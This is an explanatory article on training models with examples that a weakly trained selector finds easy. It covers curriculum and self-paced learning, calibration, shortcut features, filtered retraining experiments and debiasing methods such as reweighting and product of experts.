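# Training on the examples a weakly trained model finds easy

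## How a weakly trained model picks out easy examples

In machine learning, the easy examples in a dataset are those that a model learns to predict correctly early in training, or that even a small, weak model predicts correctly. To find them, researchers train a weak model, check which examples it gets right and with what probability, and separate those examples from the rest. Some then train a second model on the easy examples alone, or on the easy examples first and the rest later. Others discard the easy examples to save computing time. The method has been used on photographs, text, and data where a weaker model labels examples for a stronger one.

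It is harder to say what the second model learns from such a selection. One photograph of a horse may be easy because it shows the animal clearly from the side. Another may be easy because it has a photographer's watermark in the corner, and nearly every watermarked picture in the dataset shows a horse. A weak model can give both photographs the same score.

A training example is a pair: an input, such as a photograph or a question, and a label, the answer that the dataset gives for it. A classifier turns the input into a probability for each possible label, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability it puts on a label is its confidence in that label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a penalty known as the loss. For classification the usual loss on one example is

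loss = −log p(given label)

with the natural logarithm. A confidence of 0.9 in the given label costs 0.11, a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a confidence of 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss shrinks toward zero as confidence approaches 1 but never gets there, so a little more confidence always pays.

An epoch is one pass through the training set. A large network that trains for enough epochs will fit almost anything, even randomly assigned labels. A model underfits when it fails to fit the whole training set, and this can happen in three ways. The model can have too few parameters to fit some examples, however long it trains. It can train for too few epochs to fit examples that it would have fit with more training. Or it can train on too few examples. A model trained on one percent of a dataset may fit that one percent perfectly and still get much of the rest wrong.

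### The selection recipe

A weak model that serves to choose examples is a selector. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Train the selector on the dataset, or on a sample of it, and stop before it fits everything.
2. Run it over every training example and record a score, such as its confidence in the given label.
3. Keep the examples whose score is above a threshold.
4. Train a new model, usually a larger one or for longer, on what remains.

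The selector can be small and briefly trained. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted about 262,000 mathematics problems and solutions using Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which they trained for a third of an epoch. They saved five copies of the model during training, computed the loss of every example under each copy, and used a clustering algorithm to split the loss curves into two groups. About 38% of the examples landed in the hard group. They used the split to repeat the hard examples in training rather than to pick out the easy ones, but the selection works the same way. When they instead used the 2.7-billion-parameter model they wanted to train as the selector, the final accuracy was about the same, although the small selector had marked 28% fewer examples as hard.

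The score in step 2 varies between studies. The crudest rule keeps every example whose given label is the selector's top prediction, even by a narrow margin. A stricter rule requires high confidence in the given label, say 0.9. A low-loss rule ranks examples in the same order as given-label confidence when the loss is the logarithmic one above, but the two rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several selectors. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, trained ten networks briefly, averaged each image's loss over the ten, and defined the tenth of images with the lowest average loss as easy. Rules based on early learning use the whole training run and score each example by the point after which its prediction stops changing.

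These rules can select very different examples. Kishida and Nakayama used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the easiest tenth at the start of training with the easiest tenth at the end. The two sets shared between 13% and 24% of their members, depending on the network, where chance alone would give 10%. What counts as "easy" therefore depends on when the selector stops training, and two studies that both keep "the easiest examples" may be keeping mostly different ones.

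### Curricula and self-paced learning

Sorting training data by difficulty goes back at least to the early 1990s, but its modern form comes from *Curriculum Learning* by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), which defines a curriculum as a sequence of weightings of the training data. Early weightings favor the easy examples, no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the data grows at each step, and the last weighting gives the ordinary training set. Bengio and colleagues left open what makes an example easy, and in their experiments they chose the easy examples by hand. In a shape-recognition task, the easy images showed squares, circles and equilateral triangles, while the full task had rectangles, ellipses and triangles of every kind.

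Few datasets come with such a division. In 2010 Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed to let the model's own loss supply it. They gave each example i a switch v_i, a number between 0 and 1, and had the algorithm choose the switches and the model's parameters together so as to minimize

Σ v_i·L_i − λ·Σ v_i

where L_i is the loss on example i and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. (They wrote 1/K for λ and added a term that keeps the parameters small.) Without the λ term the best choice would be to switch every example off and pay nothing. The λ term is a reward for each example that stays in.

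With the parameters fixed, the losses are constants, and the objective is a sum of separate terms, v_i·(L_i − λ), one for each example. When L_i is below λ, the bracket is negative and the term is smallest at v_i = 1; when L_i is above λ, the term is smallest at v_i = 0. So the procedure keeps exactly the examples with loss below λ. The switches may also take values between 0 and 1, but this never lowers the objective further. With the logarithmic loss, L_i < λ means the same as p(given label) > e^(−λ), so a loss threshold is also a confidence threshold. *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) uses this link to set its cutoffs directly on probabilities, one small batch of data at a time.

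The algorithm sets the switches, retrains on the examples that are on, raises λ, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues trained their first selector on all the data for only two ordinary rounds, chose the first λ so that more than half the examples passed, and raised λ by 30% each round. If λ starts at 0.5, the rule admits examples with a confidence above 0.61. Three rounds later, λ is 1.10 and the required confidence has dropped to 0.33, low enough to admit examples that the model still gets wrong. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes λ as growing until every example is included.

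Kumar and colleagues also pointed out that, under this scheme, a set of examples is easy if one choice of parameters fits them all well, and no example is easy by itself. One drawback is that whatever pattern the first selector happens to fit determines which examples pass, and training on those examples in the next round strengthens the pattern. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) makes the related objection that the scheme doesn't use what people already know about the data, and that this leaves it prone to overfitting (fitting peculiarities of the training examples).

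### Confidence and calibration

Kumar and colleagues first considered calling an example easy when the model was certain about the hidden facts it had to infer, such as where the car is in a picture. They rejected this test because "certainty does not imply correctness", and used the loss instead.

A selector's confidence in the label it predicts can differ from its confidence in the label it is given. Suppose a photograph is labeled "bird", and the selector assigns a probability of 0.95 to "airplane" and 0.04 to "bird", which is a loss of 3.2 on the given label. A rule based on the predicted label would keep the photograph as one of the easiest in the set, while a rule based on the given label would discard it as one of the hardest. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) reports that an image network consistently mistook birds in flight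 against a blue sky for airplanes, at an early stage of processing. When the data have no labels, only the confidence in the predicted label is available.

A model is calibrated if its confidence in its predictions matches the share of them that are right. Say a selector makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9. It is calibrated if 900 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 700 are right.

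Selection can hide this overconfidence. Suppose the selector keeps the examples on which its confidence in the given label is at least 0.8. The 700 correct predictions pass. The 300 wrong ones fail, because the selector puts 0.9 on another label, which leaves at most 0.1 for the given one. On the 700 examples that pass, the selector has an accuracy of 100% and an average confidence of 0.9, so it looks underconfident. The filter causes the high accuracy on the selected examples, so that accuracy can't be used to judge calibration. Calibration has to be measured before selecting, or on fresh data.

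A weak model is overconfident partly because the loss keeps rewarding extra confidence after the prediction is already right. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, noted that training pushes examples further from the boundary between classes even after the network has learned to classify them. Baldock and colleagues tested how much depends on the training method by switching to a loss that doesn't reward confidence and using much smaller, steadier training steps. The average gap between the network's two highest raw outputs fell from about 16, which corresponds to odds of roughly nine million to one, to about 0.0002.

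Calibration also depends on the dataset. Suppose 95 of every 100 watermarked photographs in the training set show a horse, and a selector that has learned to use the watermark gives every watermarked photograph a 0.95 probability of "horse". The selector is perfectly calibrated on this dataset, but on a new collection where only 60 in 100 watermarked photographs show a horse, the same outputs are overconfident by 35 percentage points. A feature like the watermark, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task, is a shortcut. The five in every 100 watermarked training photographs that don't show a horse are counterexamples. Their given-label confidence is at most 0.05, so any sensible threshold removes them, and the watermark then always predicts "horse" in the selected examples.

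### What networks learn first, and whether they agree

The recipe is useful only if different weak models pick out many of the same examples, because otherwise the choice would reflect the selector's random starting point. Evidence that weak models do agree built up between 2017 and 2023, almost all of it from image classifiers that are small by present standards.

Arpit and colleagues trained the same small network 100 times for one epoch, each time from a different random start, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and many others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples were about as large as chance would produce. They also gave part of a training set random labels and found that accuracy on clean held-out data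 peaked before the network had fitted the randomly labeled examples.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, extended this to networks of different designs. For each image in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they computed the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice the error rate (45% against 24%). The stronger network first learned the images that the weaker one could learn, then others, which is what one would hope for when using a weak model to select examples for a strong one.

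Baldock and colleagues reached a similar result by looking inside trained networks. After each layer, they took a vote among the classes of an image's 30 nearest neighbors in the training set. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this vote always matches the network's final answer. Images with a shallow prediction depth also tended to be learned early, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83 across four datasets. *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models* (Albiero, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) used a score that needs no labels, the spread of the predicted probabilities, averaged over three training runs of ResNet-50. The error rates of 18 other models, some far larger, all rose with this score. However, the scores shifted noticeably with fewer than 20 epochs, which counts against very brief training.

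Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, offer an explanation simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, training computes for every example the direction in which the parameters should move to lower its loss (the gradient), then moves them along the average. Suppose there are four examples, each with one feature of its own and one that all four share, and the model has one weight per feature. Only one example contributes to the average gradient for each private weight, while all four contribute to the gradient for the shared weight. The shared weight therefore grows four times as fast, and by the time the model fits the data, it has reached 0.8 and each private weight 0.2. An unseen example with the shared feature then gets a prediction of 0.8, where the correct value is 1. If one of the original four is replaced before training with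 an example that lacks the shared feature, the new example's prediction moves only a quarter as far at the first step as those of the other three. It is a hard example, even though it isn't complicated, because it shares no feature with the others.

This arithmetic would also hold if the shared feature were irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark on photos of horses. Selectors could therefore agree on which examples are easy because they all picked up the same strong shortcut. Their agreement is good evidence that "easy" is a stable property of the data when neural networks learn from it, but weak evidence that the easy examples teach the right thing.

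In Hacohen and colleagues' tests, however, the common order disappeared when the labels were random, and also on some artificial image sets that the networks learned well. AdaBoost, which combines many simple linear classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through their first trillion words or word pieces of training and tested them on 91 small tasks. The order in which the models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks was similar across all 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even where the training data differed. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of the fixed 80% threshold. The tasks also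 measure skills, and models that learn skills in a similar order may not learn individual examples in a similar order.

There is also some doubt about whether networks learn simple patterns first because they are simple. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, reviews findings that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, and that language models' predictions follow plain word frequencies very early in training. It raises the possibility that networks favor patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that in natural data these tend to be the simple ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski's arithmetic fits this explanation well. If this is right, a weak selector will reject simple but rare examples along with the difficult ones.

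### Four reasons an example can be easy

Baldock and colleagues could separate three kinds of hard example: those that look like a different class, those that are ambiguous until one knows the label, and those that are ambiguous even then. Their easy examples all fell into a single group. But an example can have a low loss for at least four reasons, which have very different consequences for a model that trains on it.

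An example may be easy because it is typical. In Kishida and Nakayama's study, the easy images looked alike, while the hard ones were diverse. For Baldock and colleagues' network, small garden birds were the easiest birds and ostriches were difficult. A training set of such easy examples covers the task's most common cases and leaves out the rare ones.

An example may be easy because its label is correct. When Baldock and colleagues scrambled 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network at first predicted the original, correct class for the scrambled images, so a wrong label produces a high loss early in training. Removing confusing points can help even when every label is correct. Bengio and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds and trained a simple classifier either on 50 of them or only on those that fell on the correct side of the best possible boundary. The error was 17.1%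 with all the points and 16.3% with the easy ones. Picking out the easy points this way required knowing the best boundary in advance, and a selector doesn't have that information.

An example may also be easy because it needs little skill. Liu and colleagues' models learned to copy a word first, then to make simple changes to a word, and late in training to do arithmetic in several steps. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a task that chains two skills no earlier than the skills themselves. Examples that are easy in this sense teach something correct but incomplete. In the shapes experiment, a network trained only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles did poorly on the full range of shapes.

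Finally, an example may be easy because a shortcut solves it. Gangavarapu and colleagues read a low early loss as a sign that the model has found the easiest feature available. In text, that may be a familiar phrase or a sentence template, with the reasoning still unlearned. Whether a selector relies on a shortcut can depend on the size of its training set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs on the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut takes 10 bits to state and leaves 0.3 bits of correction per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The intended rule takes 990 more bits to state but saves 0.2 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total only beyond 4,950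 examples. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features as this theory predicts. By that logic, a selector trained on 1,000 examples will rate as easy whatever the shortcut gets right, even if a model trained on the whole dataset would no longer use the shortcut.

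## Retraining on what a two-epoch model gets right

A machine-learning researcher tried the crudest selection rule, keeping every image the selector classifies correctly, on the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of each. The selector trained on them for two epochs and reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researcher then ran it over the training images, discarded the ones it got wrong, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest for a full training run. The new model reached 70.8% accuracy.

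A larger test on text had a similar result. It used 500,000 texts labeled positive or negative, and both models were copies of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification. The selector trained on 20,000 of them and reached 91.5% accuracy. Of the other 480,000, the researcher kept those that the selector predicted correctly, which would be about 439,000 at that accuracy. The second model trained on these and reached 93.4%, so the error rate fell by about a fifth.

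This gain is odd because the selector already has a perfect score on the second model's training data. The second model could have fitted those data just as well by reproducing the selector, mistakes included. The researcher suggested that the result might show an inductive bias, a tendency of the training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, but didn't claim to have an explanation. Neither cat-and-dog model used data augmentation, which shows a network randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. Augmentation is known to help models that learn from another model's labels, so it could otherwise have explained the gain.

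Two variants failed. In one, the researcher kept all the data but replaced every label with the selector's prediction, and the second model did no better than the selector. That result counts against the idea that the second model's gain came simply from longer training, though the researcher added that augmentation or other noise in training could change it. In the other variant, the researcher kept only the examples that the selector got right with high confidence. The researcher wrote in one remark that this makes the second model much worse, and in another, added in October 2023, that the gain disappears. These remarks don't quite match. They could both be true if "much worse" means worse than a model trained on all the examples the selector got right, but neither includes a figure.

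The selector is also an easy model to beat. A model trained at full length on all 10,000 images would probably have beaten both models, but the experiment doesn't include one, or a model trained on a random subset of the same size as the selected one. Without these, we can't tell whether the selection was any better than ordinary training. The researcher also gave only one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs. The 5.2-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 2,000 test images, but a two-epoch model's accuracy can depend a good deal on its random starting point. No one seems to have published a replication of the exact experiment.

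### What the true labels add

Keeping only the correct predictions requires the true labels, so the filter passes on information that the selector lacks. Suppose the selector calls a cat a dog. Labeling every image with the selector's prediction would put this one in the new training set as a dog, and the new model would learn the mistake. Filtering leaves the image out, and the new model can end up treating it like the other cats.

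*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows how much this can matter in a simple geometric setting. The examples are points scattered evenly in all directions around a center, and a flat boundary through the center divides the two classes. The selector is another flat boundary, tilted away from the true one, and its error rate is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The filter keeps an example if its label matches the selector's. It can also require the example to lie far from the selector's boundary, where such a selector is confident, or close to it.

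Suppose all the labels are correct and the angle between the selector's boundary and the true one is 60 degrees. The selector then has an error rate of one third, close to the 34.4% of the cat-and-dog selector. The filter keeps only examples on which the selector and the truth agree, so both boundaries fit them perfectly, as does every boundary in between. Swapping the two boundaries would leave the selected set unchanged, so with plenty of data, training puts the new boundary halfway between them, 30 degrees from the truth, and the error rate drops to one sixth.

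If the researcher relabels everything, the new boundary matches the selector's and nothing improves. The confident filter has nearly the same effect. The selector is seldom wrong far from its boundary, so the filter has little to remove, and what remains looks much like the relabeled data. With the least-squares training that Dohmatob and colleagues use, keeping only correct examples more than one standard deviation from the selector's boundary gives an error rate of about 29%. At two standard deviations, the error rate is about 32%, and nearly all of the gain is gone. The informative examples are the ones the selector was unsure about, because the filter removes the most mistakes there.

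This reproduces the direction of all three results, but not their size. The real error rate fell by much less than half, from 34.4% to 29.2%, and neural networks' decision boundaries aren't flat. Still, it makes the results somewhat less puzzling by showing that a perfect score on the selected data doesn't mean a model has learned the selector's rule, since the true rule also scores perfectly on that data.

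Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ran a larger test of what a correctness filter adds. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, used it to generate answers for millions of new matrices, and trained fresh models on those answers. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original. When a checker kept only the answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled, averaged over five runs. By their figures, the new model still outperformed the original when the checker let through about half of the wrong answers.

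The first model's own confidence was a poor substitute for the checker. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a language model summarize news articles and kept the summaries it gave the highest probability. A model trained on those summaries did beat the original model. They attribute the improvement to the articles, most of which the original model hadn't trained on.

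Comparisons of the two kinds of filter on standard benchmarks also mostly favor correctness. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) used deliberately corrupted labels, so agreement with the given label was only a rough sign that a prediction was correct. On CIFAR-100, a model retrained on the images where prediction and label agreed reached 30.0% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for one retrained on the half with the most confident predictions and 23.5% for the initial model (averages of three runs). However, the confidence filter ignored the given labels, so the gap reflects the value of those labels more than the value of low-confidence predictions.

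In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) did include random subsets of equal size for comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on quiz answers from a 1-billion-parameter one. It scored 69.3% with randomly chosen answers, 69.2% with the small model's most confident answers, and 73.7% with answers that a separate network judged likely to be correct. That network had learned from other questions with known answers, so here too the gain depended on true labels. On chess puzzles, choosing by confidence beat choosing at random in most of their tests.

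A selected set also carries over what the selector has learned, good or bad. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) describes nearly the reverse of the cat-and-dog experiment. Wallace trained a network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, with its wrong predictions as their labels. A new network trained only on this set reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set, where guessing would give 10%. Wallace suggests that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues gave an example of what might leak. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call a horse on grass a frog, and the second network will learn the same association from that label. This helps the second network recognize real frogs,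 many of which sit on something green.

### Why confident examples may teach less

The flat-boundary setting has no shortcuts, but an invented example shows what effect they could have. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items in two equally common classes. A superficial cue matches the label on 600 items, contradicts it on 100, and is absent from the other 300. The selector has learned to use only the cue, and it guesses when there is none. It gets the 600 right, the 100 wrong and about half of the 300 right, for an accuracy of about 75%. If it is calibrated, its confidence is 0.86 on items with a cue (600 of 700) and 0.5 on the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the two groups.

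| Items (invented figures) | Full dataset | Selector is correct | Selector is correct and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue matches the label | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No cue | 300 | about 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 750 | 600 |

In the confident set, the cue predicts every label, so a new model can fit the set by learning only the cue. If it does, it scores 75%, like the selector. The correct set also contains about 150 items whose labels the cue doesn't predict, and to fit those the model has to learn the real pattern or memorize them. Suppose it learns enough to get 80% of such items right and still follows the cue wherever there is one. On 1,000 new items with the same mix, it then gets 600 right by following the cue and 240 right without it, for an accuracy of 84%.

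The confident filter can even leave the new model less accurate than the selector. If the selector had also learned a faint second cue that let it get 60% of the 300 right, its overall accuracy would be 78%. None of the items that reveal that cue would pass the confidence threshold, so the new model would reach only 75%.

The size of the gain should depend on how the selector guesses when the cue is missing. If it guesses haphazardly, the 150 surviving items are a fair sample of the items without a cue. But if it always answers "dog", the surviving items without a cue are all dogs, so the new model learns that no cue means dog and gains nothing. Real selectors probably fall somewhere in between.

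Both filters also discard all 100 counterexamples, as with the watermarked horses, so even the model trained on the correct set may rely on the cue more than a model trained on everything would. A test set with the original mix of items can hide this. On such a set, the model that follows the cue gets 84% right and looks better than a model that ignores the cue and gets 80% right by the real pattern. If the cue matched the label in only half of the 700 items that carry it, the first model would get 350 plus 240 right, or 59%, and the second would stay at 80%. The cat-and-dog experiment had no test set that weakened the cue in this way, so its results don't show how much of the 70.8% comes from the animals and how much from their backgrounds.

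## Overconfidence on examples that a shortcut solves

To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut, researchers need test examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made such examples by planting a shortcut in MNLI, a real dataset of 392,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral), so random guessing is about 33% accurate.

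They numbered the three labels 0, 1 and 2 and put one of these numbers in front of the second sentence in 30% of the pairs, leaving the other 70% unchanged. The number matched the true label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the numbered pairs, depending on the experiment, and matched a wrong label in the rest. They also built two test sets, one in which the number always matches the true label and one in which it never does. A model that reads only the number scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

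BERT did almost exactly that within the first 10,000 training steps, when its accuracy approached 100% on the matching test set and fell to almost 0% on the other. The pattern was strongest when 90% of the numbers matched, but it also appeared at 60%. The 60% result makes sense because even a calibrated model that used only the number would give a probability of 0.6 to the label the number stands for, so it would always predict that label.

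By the end of training, the models also used the sentences. With 90% matching numbers, final accuracy was 97.1% on the matching test set and 61.7% on the other. With 60% matching numbers, it was 90.9% and 78.5%. Both models scored about 84% on the original test set, which has no numbers, so an ordinary test did not show the difference.

### Too few examples, repeated several times

Utama and colleagues found that a model stopped early in training had too little confidence to be a good selector of the pairs that a shortcut solves. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess. They then trained a selector on 2,000 examples for three epochs, and its predictions were confident. Counting repeats, the two selectors processed 5,000 and 6,000 examples, so the repetition probably explains most of the difference.

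The confidence matters because it sets the weights for training the main model. In the simplest method, example reweighting, the loss on each example is

loss = −(1 − p_b) · log p_d

where p_b is the selector's confidence in the given label and p_d is the main model's. Suppose an unsure selector puts 0.4 on the given label when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.7, and the main model trains on nearly the same mix as before. If a confident selector puts 0.95 and 0.02 on the given label in the same two cases, the weights are 0.05 and 0.98, so an example that contradicts the shortcut counts about twenty times as much as one that the shortcut solves.

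A useful selector for this purpose has therefore trained on too little data and overfitted it. Utama and colleagues chose the number of examples and epochs so that the selector got 60% to 70% of unseen training examples right and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Its average confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by at least 14 percentage points. For MNLI, 2,000 examples were enough, about half a percent of the dataset. The selector may memorize the counterexamples among those 2,000, but this does little harm because it scores the other 390,000 examples without having trained on them.

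Selectors with different random starts and samples performed similarly, scoring between 61% and 65% over ten runs on MNLI, although the researchers also saw one that never did better than chance. To test whether the selectors used known shortcuts, Utama and colleagues split the test items by whether a simple classifier could solve them from the word overlap between the sentences. The selectors got 79% to 85% of the solvable items right and 56% to 59% of the others. The gap was similar when the researchers split the items using a classifier given only the second sentence.

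The selectors therefore used both shortcuts. But 56% is far above 33%, so they also got many items right that word overlap doesn't solve. The weights discount those items too, whether the selectors solved them through another shortcut or some understanding of the sentences.

### Product of experts and annealing

Utama and colleagues also tried the selector with a method called product of experts. It multiplies the selector's and the main model's probabilities for each label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and computes the loss on the combined prediction:

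loss = −log softmax(log p_d + log p_b), taken at the given label

Here softmax is the function that turns the sums back into probabilities. Training changes only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Suppose the main model starts by giving all three labels equal probability, so the combined prediction is the same as the selector's. If the selector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and the main model learns little from the example, whereas a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9. In a third method, confidence regularization, the main model learns to imitate another model trained on the full dataset, whose outputs are first softened on the examples the selector finds easy.

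Giving so many examples little weight can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. To limit this loss, Utama and colleagues added an annealing step, which makes the selector less confident as training goes on. The step raises each of the selector's probabilities to a power α and rescales them, with α falling steadily from 1 to 0.8. A confidence of 0.95 in the given label becomes about 0.90, so the example's weight doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. If α falls to 0, every example ends up with the same weight. When the researchers tried this on another task, the main model went back to relying on the shortcut, so even a late return to ordinary training can undo the effect of the reweighting.

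### What the main models gained and lost

For MNLI, the main test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. For example, "the doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply that the actor danced, but a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment". Such a model scores 50% on HANS, which has only two possible answers, entailment or not.

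The table's results for models with a briefly trained selector are averages over five runs. The hand-built selectors use features chosen to detect word overlap. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the source of the product-of-experts result, uses a linear classifier as its selector, with features such as the share of the second sentence's words that appear in the first.

| Training of the main model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
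|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting, hand-built selector | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting, briefly trained selector | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| The same with annealing | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts, hand-built selector | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Product of experts, briefly trained selector | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| The same with annealing | 81.9% | 66.8% |

The briefly trained selector improved HANS accuracy about as much as the hand-built ones, although nobody had specified the shortcut in advance. But it reduced accuracy more on ordinary MNLI items, by 3.1 points under reweighting compared with 1.0 for the hand-built selector. Of the three methods, confidence regularization lost the least MNLI accuracy, scoring 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS.

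The HANS average doesn't show how much of the problem remained. On items whose second sentence is a continuous piece of the first, ordinary BERT was right 99.5% of the time when the first sentence entailed the second and 7.4% of the time when it didn't. Reweighting raised the 7.4% to 34.5%, so the main model still got about two thirds of these counterexamples wrong.

On FEVER, where a model checks claims against evidence, some wording in the claims predicts the label. Reweighting raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6% on a test set where the wording is less predictive, and from 85.6% to 87.2% on the ordinary test set. The second gain may be partly because the ordinary test set has a different mix of labels from the training data.

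The largest changes came on QQP, a set of 362,000 question pairs from the website Quora, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Its counterpart to HANS is PAWS, in which pairs with nearly the same words often differ in meaning. F1 for each label combines precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of pairs with that label that it finds. Reweighting raised F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered F1 for duplicates from 48.7 to 43.7 on PAWS and from 87.9 to 75.7 on the ordinary test data. Part of this pattern could come from the model answering "not a duplicate" more often in general, so the 52-point gain probably overstates how much better it compares meanings.

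HANS is much easier for recent models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models on 300 of its items, and several scored between 89% and 94%. A model with 0.8 billion parameters scored only 67.7%, and its confidence was poorly calibrated. The BERT results are still useful evidence of what a weak selector picks out, but they don't describe what current models can do.

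### Whether the selector has to be overconfident

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about confidence. In their analysis, the selector's probabilities should match what the shortcut alone predicts. An ideally trained main model's output for each label is then the label's true probability given the whole input, divided by the selector's probability for that label, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

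Suppose there are two labels, and "entailment" is right for 80% of sentence pairs of a certain kind. If an overconfident selector gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95, the main model compares 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, with 0.2/0.05, or 4, and picks the wrong label. If the selector gives it 0.7 instead, the main model compares 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, with 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and picks the right one. The main model picks the less likely label exactly when the selector gives the more likely label more than its true probability.

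Xiong and colleagues tested this with a selector that, like Utama's, had trained on a small part of MNLI. They tried two adjustments to its outputs to improve its calibration, and the better one cut its calibration error by about four fifths. With product of experts, the main model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS, averaged over five runs. The gain on MNLI is well outside the spread between runs, but the gain on HANS is within it.

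The two findings are compatible. A selector that scores every example at about 0.4 is useless because it hardly separates one from another. One adjustment that Xiong and colleagues used moderates the probabilities without changing any predicted label, and it helped too. Utama and colleagues didn't compare main models trained with each of their two selectors, so their case for high confidence rests mainly on how the weights work. The selector probably needs to separate the examples clearly, and overconfidence is an easy but somewhat wasteful way to do that.

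### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, made the selector exaggerate by changing its loss. They used generalized cross-entropy,

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the confidence in the given label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. Its gradient is −p^(q−1) times the gradient of p, while the gradient of the ordinary loss is −p^(−1) times the gradient of p. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of p^q:

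generalized gradient = p^q · ordinary gradient

With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example with a confidence of 0.9, 0.20 at a confidence of 0.1, and 0.04 at 0.01. Examples that the selector gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on its training, and it keeps strengthening whatever it learned first. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced this loss to make a model ignore examples with wrong labels. Nam and colleagues used it to make the selector ignore correctly labeled counterexamples, which the loss does not distinguish from mislabeled examples.

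The main model trains alongside the selector. Each example's weight is the selector's loss divided by the sum of the two models' losses. If the selector's loss on an example is 0.05 and the main model's is 0.5, the weight is 0.09. If the selector's loss is 3 instead, the weight is 0.86.

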